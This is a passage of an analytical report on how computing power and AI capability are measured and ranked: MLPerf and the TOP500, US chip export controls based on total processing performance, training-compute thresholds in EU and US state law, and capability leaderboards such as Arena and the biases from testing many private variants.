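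AIPerf became the basis of a Chinese list, AIPerf500, and Peng Cheng Laboratory's own machine took first place. HPC AI500 published some results but never grew into a regular list of anything like 500 machines. Neither has had much influence abroad. Pilz and colleagues drew on the TOP500 and on results from MLPerf, an American-led benchmark, but mention neither Chinese ranking in the sources they disclose. (They withhold their Chinese sources, so they may have used AIPerf500 without saying so.)

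Both rankings reasonably addressed a known problem, but they relied on image-recognition networks just as the industry was moving to large language models. Linpack could stay the same for decades because solving linear equations remains useful, but a ranking based on AI workloads has to keep changing its test, so its new scores can't be compared with its old ones.

### MLPerf

MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons now runs, measures how long a system takes to train a specified model to a set quality, and doesn't count operations. Lower precision or skipping zeros therefore improves the score only if it makes the training finish sooner. Extra passes through the data worsen the score because they take time.

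In the closed division, all entrants train essentially the same model, while the open division allows other methods. The result for each task is an average over several runs, excluding the fastest and slowest, so a single lucky run has little effect. MLCommons gives no overall score. The benchmark's designers argued that different users would need different weights for the tasks, and that an average would mean little when many entrants skip some tasks.

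Skipping tasks is also the easiest way for a manufacturer to look good, because it can enter only those that suit its chips. Readers can infer little from the gaps, since the manufacturer may have lacked time to prepare more entries. Large companies can spend months tuning software for a known model. MLPerf limits this advantage by letting entrants adopt each other's training settings during the review, and reviewers check for models that learn suspiciously fast compared with reference runs. But an entrant can still write software that speeds up the chosen model and little else.

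The tests can also become too short. In November 2023, the month of Eagle's debut, Microsoft used 10,752 H100s in Azure to complete MLPerf's GPT-3 task in about four minutes. The task is only a small part of a full model's training. A four-minute run is little evidence of whether a cluster can keep working for weeks, and restarts alone reduced Beam's average utilization by three percentage points. Linpack tests endurance better, at least on machines where it runs for hours.

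Time to a set quality still seems the best of these measures for comparing AI computers, because it is the hardest to improve without doing something useful. It is weaker as a ranking because it produces a table of results by task and machine size, which buyers can use but which gives ministers no overall rank to announce.

### Why AI clusters are missing from the TOP500

TOP500 (2026) describes the 27 new systems of November 2026 as the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The Next Platform counted 45 a year earlier. The list's total speed still rose by 4.4 percent in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, and the minimum speed rose by 7.3 percent, according to Открытые системы. The number of systems with GPUs or other accelerators rose from 276 to 291, so at least 15 of the 27 new systems probably had them.

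Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low in new entries to AI data centres' demand for new hardware. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report, also cites the shift of investment towards AI. This is plausible, since scientific centres compete with much richer buyers for the same chips. But China's withdrawal and longer replacement cycles would also reduce new entries, and nobody has separated the effects of the three.

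The low number doesn't mean that the world built few large computers. In 2024 Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that Microsoft was adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month, and that Eagle's entry had used only a fraction of the planned machine (Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*). He was promoting his employer, but if he was right, seven months of Microsoft's additions would match the combined Linpack speed of the November 2026 list.

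Pilz and colleagues say companies don't submit because running Linpack takes machines and engineers away from profitable work, and because a detailed entry could reveal their strategy to competitors. They add that companies can also get publicity from a blog post without following anyone's rules. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running HPL a distraction for the owners of private clusters.

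The cost of machine time is the weakest of these reasons. Eagle's official run used 14,400 GPUs for 32.5 minutes, or 7,800 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $23,000, which is trivial next to the hundreds of millions of dollars the machine must have cost. Preparation and failed attempts would multiply the cost, but even 20 such runs would come to about $470,000, a small advertising expense if the company wanted the publicity.

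A better explanation is that the score is becoming irrelevant to these machines, or even embarrassing. An H100 still has a lot of FP64 hardware. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100 and similar H200 GPUs in March 2025. Lockwood finds that H100 machines reach 36 to 43 teraflop/s per GPU on HPL and that the score grows in proportion to the number of nodes on a suitable network. Colossus would have scored 7 to 9 exaflop/s by that rule, more than three times LineShine's score. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the machines the rule is based on, and Colossus's network may not suit such a run, but the margin is large enough to cast doubt on whether LineShine is the world's fastest computer, even on Linpack.

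A cluster of newer chips could score much lower. Each B300 peaks at 1.2 teraflop/s in native FP64, so 100,000 of them could score at most 0.12 exaflop/s, less than the machine that ranked 21st in June 2026. The cluster would rank below Fugaku, which is six years old, even though it would cost billions of dollars and have a peak of about 225 exaflop/s in BF16.

### Estimating clusters from public evidence

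Since owners of AI supercomputers don't submit scores, Pilz and colleagues collected their own data on machines that started operating up to March 2025. They searched the web in 12-day windows for terms such as "GPU cluster" and found over 20,000 websites. A language model extracted names and chip counts from these sites, yielding about 2,500 possible machines, which people then checked. For machines on the TOP500, the researchers could work out the number of AI chips from the number of accelerator cores.

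Their speed estimate is simple:

**speed = number of chips × advertised peak without sparsity**

They count only chips on one campus and leave out machines less than 1 percent as fast as the leading one at the time. These rules block several of the tricks in the hypothetical announcement above. But the result is still a theoretical peak, closer to Rpeak than to Rmax, and it can't show whether the network is good enough for the chips to work together.

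The leading AI machines' 16-bit speed grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while the 64-bit speed of the TOP500's leader had historically grown about 1.45-fold a year. Colossus, the fastest AI machine, had a peak speed of 200 exaflop/s. El Capitan, which then led the TOP500, had 22 percent of that. Companies' share of the machines' total speed rose from about 40 percent to 80 percent.

The data set covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's, and government machines are easier to find than private ones. Coverage is better for the machines that matter most to AI development, and the data set includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. The estimates of hardware cost should be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases. They are too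 rough to rank two similar machines but good enough to track a cost that doubles every year.

The choice of precision affects even these careful estimates. The American machines in the data total 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 4.8. Pilz and colleagues also give the totals as 850,000 and 110,000 "H100-equivalents", which are based on each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits. By this measure, the ratio for the same machines is 7.7, which makes China's position look much weaker.

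Epoch AI maintains the data set and now also tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images and building permits. This helps to distinguish finished buildings from announced ones, but satellite images can't show which chips are inside. Another approach is to estimate how many chips each company owns, wherever they are. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Eagle is the only machine in the TOP500's top ten that belongs to such a company.

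## Compute limits in law for chips and training runs

Under a legal limit on computing power, regulators rank chips or models by a single number and require a licence or extra safety work for any above a cut-off. TOP500 entrants want the highest score, but a company facing a legal limit wants the most useful product that scores just below the cut-off. Companies can therefore game the limit by lowering the score without proportionally reducing what the limit is supposed to restrict.

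### Two older measures

In the 1990s American export rules ranked computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. Like the TOP500's Rpeak, CTP came from the specification, so an exporter could work it out without running a test. Operations on shorter numbers earned less credit:

**weight = 1/3 + bits / 96**

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds and a 16-bit one as half.

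The limits soon applied to ordinary products. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, because the computer was fast enough to fall under export controls. The United States raised the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia 27-fold, from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002.

In 2006 the United States switched to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only operations of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it isn't, then adds up the results. The limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflop/s and has since risen to 70.

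APP suits the machines that the TOP500 ranks, but it captures little of what AI chips can do. NVIDIA's B300 peaks at 1.2 teraflop/s in FP64, so fifty of them would score at most 54 (50 × 1.2 × 0.9), not counting the CPUs. Their combined BF16 peak is about 112 petaflop/s. American rules still use APP for whole computers, but the government needed another measure for AI.

### Total processing performance

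In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, was at least 4,800.

Companies pointed out that there were several ways to calculate the speed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which writes export controls for the US Commerce Department, therefore defined the product more tightly in October 2023 and called it total processing performance (TPP):

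**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

The exporter uses whichever precision gives the highest result and gets no credit for skipped zeros (sparsity).

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation removes most of the inflation in speeds advertised at lower precision. The H100 reaches 989 teraflop/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, but its TPP is almost the same in both, at 15,824 (989 × 16) and 15,832 (1,979 × 8).

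The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the A100's 16-bit speed as 312 teraflop/s, which makes its TPP 4,992. These are the figures for five NVIDIA chips:

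| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflop/s) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The 4,800 and 5.92 thresholds are just below the figures for the A100, which came out in 2020. The bureau probably based them on that chip, since an independent estimate of military risk would be unlikely to come so close to one product's figures.

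### Chips built to fit under the line

The A800 and H800 were NVIDIA's answer to the 2022 rule. The company cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second and left the AI arithmetic alone, so the chips failed one of the two conditions and needed no licence. (It also cut the H800's FP64 speed from 67 teraflop/s to 1, which ruined the chip for Linpack but hardly matters for AI.)

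Slower links hurt training, but engineers can partly compensate with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. It dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls about a year after the first rule.

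NVIDIA then designed the H20 around the new thresholds. The 2023 rule had a lower tier, in which a seller had to notify the bureau before exporting to China. A data-centre chip fell into this tier if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls outside the tier because its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400 and its density is 9 percent below 3.2.

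The H20's density is low partly because the rule counts the chip's whole area, including unused silicon. The chip is as large as an H100, but much of its arithmetic capacity is disabled. A chip half the size with the same TPP would have a density of 5.8, and NVIDIA would have had to notify the bureau of its sales.

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. To produce one token of an answer, a chip has to read all the parameters the model uses. Take a model with 30 billion parameters in BF16, or 60 gigabytes:

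- An H20 reads 60 gigabytes in 15 milliseconds, which allows up to 67 tokens per second for one user.
- An H100 needs 18 milliseconds, which allows up to 56.

A chip that serves many users at once reads the parameters once for all of them, so its arithmetic speed starts to matter. The roofline model puts the arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users for the H20 and about 295 for the H100, ignoring the memory traffic for each user's own text. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for answering questions one at a time, although TPP ranks it far below the H100 for both uses.

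The government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth. That summer it agreed to allow H20 sales after all. The A800, H800 and H20 were each legal to sell for about a year before new controls restricted them, long enough to equip a large data centre.

### What applies in late 2026

The government has since loosened the controls on chips and tightened those on remote use. On 15 January 2026 the bureau stopped refusing licences for chips like the H200 by default and began judging applications from China case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

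To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The bandwidth limit sensibly applies a lesson from the H20. But the H200 qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier. The change reflects a different policy towards China, since the way TPP is measured had not changed.

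A limit on shipping chips does little if the customer can rent the same chips abroad. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated (Holland & Knight, 2026). The guidance did not settle the case of a foreign data centre that owns the chips and rents them to Chinese customers.

A new rule addressed that case on 19 November 2026. It is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based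 in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 0.75 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, nearly three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese company willing to spend several months on training could therefore still rent enough hardware for a model of that scale without anyone needing a licence.

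The total covers "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether the bureau would add them together, and whether to serve Chinese customers from separate equipment. Operators may split their equipment to stay below the limit, much as owners on the TOP500 split their servers into many clusters to take more places on the list. They have less reason to do so if the customer wants to train one large model, which needs closely connected chips.

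The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had declined to enforce since May of that year. That scheme would also have restricted exports of the parameters of some AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With its repeal, American export controls have gone back to limiting hardware, and limits on training compute are mainly in the laws of the European Union and two American states.

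### Estimating a training run

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes:

**6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only that part. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much.

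A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the utilization and the running time. At 40 percent utilization, 16,384 H100s would take about 64 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both approaches.

The two methods rarely give exactly the same total, and it isn't always obvious whether to count generating training data with another model, abandoned runs or further training of a finished model. Heim and Koessler think the details are not critical, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, so an error of 30 percent equals only about two months of growth. This argument works well for studying trends, but an error of that size can decide whether a law applies to a model near its limit.

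### Thresholds for models

Three laws now use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
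| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

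The example model takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is well above the European threshold and well below the American ones. With its 400 billion parameters, it would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that threshold and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

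The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its compute estimate and the method it used, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can now also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

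Freshfields explain that the Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so very few companies that modify a model will become its provider.

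None of these laws bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to trigger reporting. A rough measure can be good enough for deciding whom to examine but much too rough for deciding what to prohibit.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, base their defence of compute thresholds mainly on that distinction. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But they argue that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A cloud company can also check it without learning the developer's secrets. And since compute costs money, a threshold spares small developers.

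They conclude that compute should be an initial filter, and that tests of the model should then determine which precautions it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and opposes using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She notes that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. Two models with the same training compute are also treated the same, even if only one has had safety training. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, and one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors.

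Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so their training took roughly 7 × 10²³ and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. The smaller model used about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's point, though much less strongly than the parameter counts do.

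### Better methods and distillation

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²³ by December 2026. The estimate is uncertain, but even at a much slower rate, models below a fixed threshold would within a few years match the performance that once required crossing it.

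The largest training runs have also grown, so the leading models stay above the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore tends to cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but miss those who reach it later with better methods. That is acceptable if regulators mainly want early warning, but it is a serious weakness if the danger comes from many people having the capability.

With distillation, the later models take even less compute to train. A developer has a strong model produce examples and trains a smaller one on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to improve several existing small models. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take less than 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. That figure excludes the compute used to train R1.

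The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a covered model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. DeepSeek's small distilled models would have fallen far below that threshold.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to economise on compute. This is true, but the effect is probably minor. At $3 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilization, the example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $76 million on H100s. Halving the compute would save $38 million, so developers already have a strong reason to economise without any law.

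### Compute spent after the main training run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total. They also cited estimates that improvements after training could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By the upper estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵.

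Their recommendation has become less sound as later training stages have grown. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason at length, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. This additional training took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3's own training. But in July 2025 xAI said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the initial training. European and Californian lawmakers were right to include later stages in the compute total.

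No threshold includes the compute a model uses to answer questions. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, solved 71.0 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition with one attempt each. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7 percent. The training compute was the same in both cases, so a law based on it would treat both cases identically. Hooker made this objection before reasoning models became common, and their spread has strengthened it.

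### How many important models does the filter miss?

Hooker and her critics disagree more about how much error is acceptable in a filter than about how well compute measures risk. The filter's value depends mostly on how often it misses dangerous models. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but a dangerous model below it may get no official attention at all.

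Since 2024, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has had a mixed record of catching leading models. Many of the leading American models probably exceeded it. But DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model when it came out, needed only about a third of that compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2, another leading open model of 2025, used 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator would hardly want to overlook these two models, because anyone can download and modify them.

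A ranking by training compute can also put a single company's models in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

Lowering the European threshold to 10²⁴ would cover R1 and Kimi K2, along with many less capable models. Heim and Koessler see more efficient methods as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise one include cheaper computing, which brings more small developers over a fixed threshold each year, and evidence that models just above the threshold are safe.

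Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year and replacing compute alone with an index of several measures. The percentile would keep the threshold current, but developers would lose one of the main advantages of using compute, which is being sure before training whether the law would apply. An index that included test results would have the same drawback.

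A simpler remedy is to keep the threshold and let officials add models that fall below it. The Commission can do this for models below 10²⁵, but developers then have less certainty. California's law gives officials no such power, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

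## Ranking AI models by one capability score

Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Capability indices instead reduce the finished model's test results to one number. Three widely quoted indices use quite different methods.

### A weighted average of tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index with this formula, where the weights add up to 1:

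**index = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …**

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), hard part of CritPt v2 (10%) |
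| General | AA-Omniscience (10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing), HLE-Diamond (10%) |

Most of these tests produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects, produces an Elo rating like a chess player's, based partly on AI judges that compare two models' work. To include this rating in the average, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A model rated 1,500 therefore gets 7.5 of the 15 available points, and a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,500 instead, the same lead would add a full point. The choice of scale therefore affects how much differences on this test count in the index, in addition to the test's assigned weight.

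Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Weights 50/50 | Weights 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 68 |
| Model B | 60 | 72 | 66 | 64.8 |

Model A takes the lead as soon as the first test counts for more than 52.4 percent. Weights in actual indices have changed by more than that. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests in which models work as agents to 34 percent and cut the general category to 18 percent. Since October all four categories have counted equally. The company also publishes indices for single professions, and a bank should probably prefer the one for finance and accounting to the main index. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase 30 percent of the finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the main one.

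The judges for AA-Briefcase are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose products the index ranks. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three to limit favouritism. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores rose slightly and the ranking hardly changed when it upgraded the AI graders for several other tests in August 2026. This stability is reassuring, but HPL's accuracy check doesn't require a judge.

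### Ability estimated from many tests

The research group Epoch AI treats tests as exams of unknown difficulty. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a formula from educational testing, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI gives an example with two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4:

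| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula can also be used to estimate a model's ability from its score. A score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI implies an ability of about 150, while the same score on WeirdML implies about 157. If a model scored 72 percent on both and the tests were equally noisy, the best estimate would be about 151. ARC-AGI has more influence because its steeper slope gives a more precise estimate of ability.

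The data determine the weights, but Epoch AI still chooses the tests. A collection with many mathematics and programming tests will favour models that are good at those subjects.

The difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities. Many solutions fit equally well. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It publishes a 90 percent interval for the other models and includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent.

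This method doesn't require every model to be run on the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed it at Epoch AI with funding from Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

### Ratings from votes

Arena, earlier known as LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes instead of fixed tests. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues opened the website in April 2023 and describe it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes.

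The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))**

Here a and b are the two models' ratings. The formula is the same as Epoch AI's, except that an opponent replaces the test and the slope is 1. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 75 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1. Under the formula these multiply, so A has odds of 4.5 to 1 of beating C, or an 82 percent chance, even if no one has voted on A and C directly.

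That prediction assumes preferences are consistent, so that a model that beats model B will also do well against the models B beats. The published ratings use a scale like the one in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time.

Arena accounts for uncertainty when it ranks models. Under Chiang and colleagues' method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margin of error lies entirely above its own. If three models have margins of 1490–1510, 1485–1500 and 1460–1484, the first two share first place and the third ranks third. The TOP500, by contrast, gave Aurora and JUPITER different ranks, although their scores were only 1.2 percent apart.

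Voters don't always prefer the more accurate answer. When Arena first corrected for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more biases, found in May 2026 in votes from conversations that had started with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases.

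The top places can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change the order at the top. The analysis looks for the most damaging votes to remove, so chance would rarely have this effect, but people who want to cheat also choose their votes deliberately. The same paper cites an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the leading ranks.

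### The best of 27 variants

A company can also raise its rating without false votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models.

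"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for images. It found ten private variants from Google. Several of the researchers, including Sara Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds, work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper.

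The gain from choosing the best result is easiest to see if all the variants are equally good. Each rating then differs from the true value only by random error, which follows a bell curve. A particular variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46 percent. The average error of the best one is:

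**∫ z × 27 × φ(z) × Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ 2.0 standard errors**

In this formula φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Any of the 27 variants can come first, and Φ(z)²⁶ is the chance that the other 26 all score lower. The same calculation for other numbers of variants shows that the gain soon levels off:

| Variants tested | Expected error of the best (standard errors) |
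|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

This is the same effect as repeating a Linpack run and submitting the best score, but ratings based on votes are much noisier than Linpack scores. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 rating points, so the best of 27 equal variants would score roughly 13 points too high. Users would hardly notice a 13-point lead, which means winning 52 percent of the time, but it can still move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

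Singh and colleagues tested this on the site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### What Arena disputes

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

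Arena's case is stronger on the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent simulated figures, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from 20. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the result of the calculation above for 50 equal variants.

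Arena also says the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but it shrinks slowly. If a model keeps 3,000 votes from before its release, three fifths of the bias remains after 2,000 new votes and a tenth remains after 27,000, long after the launch publicity has ended. Leaving out the pre-release votes would remove the bias immediately.

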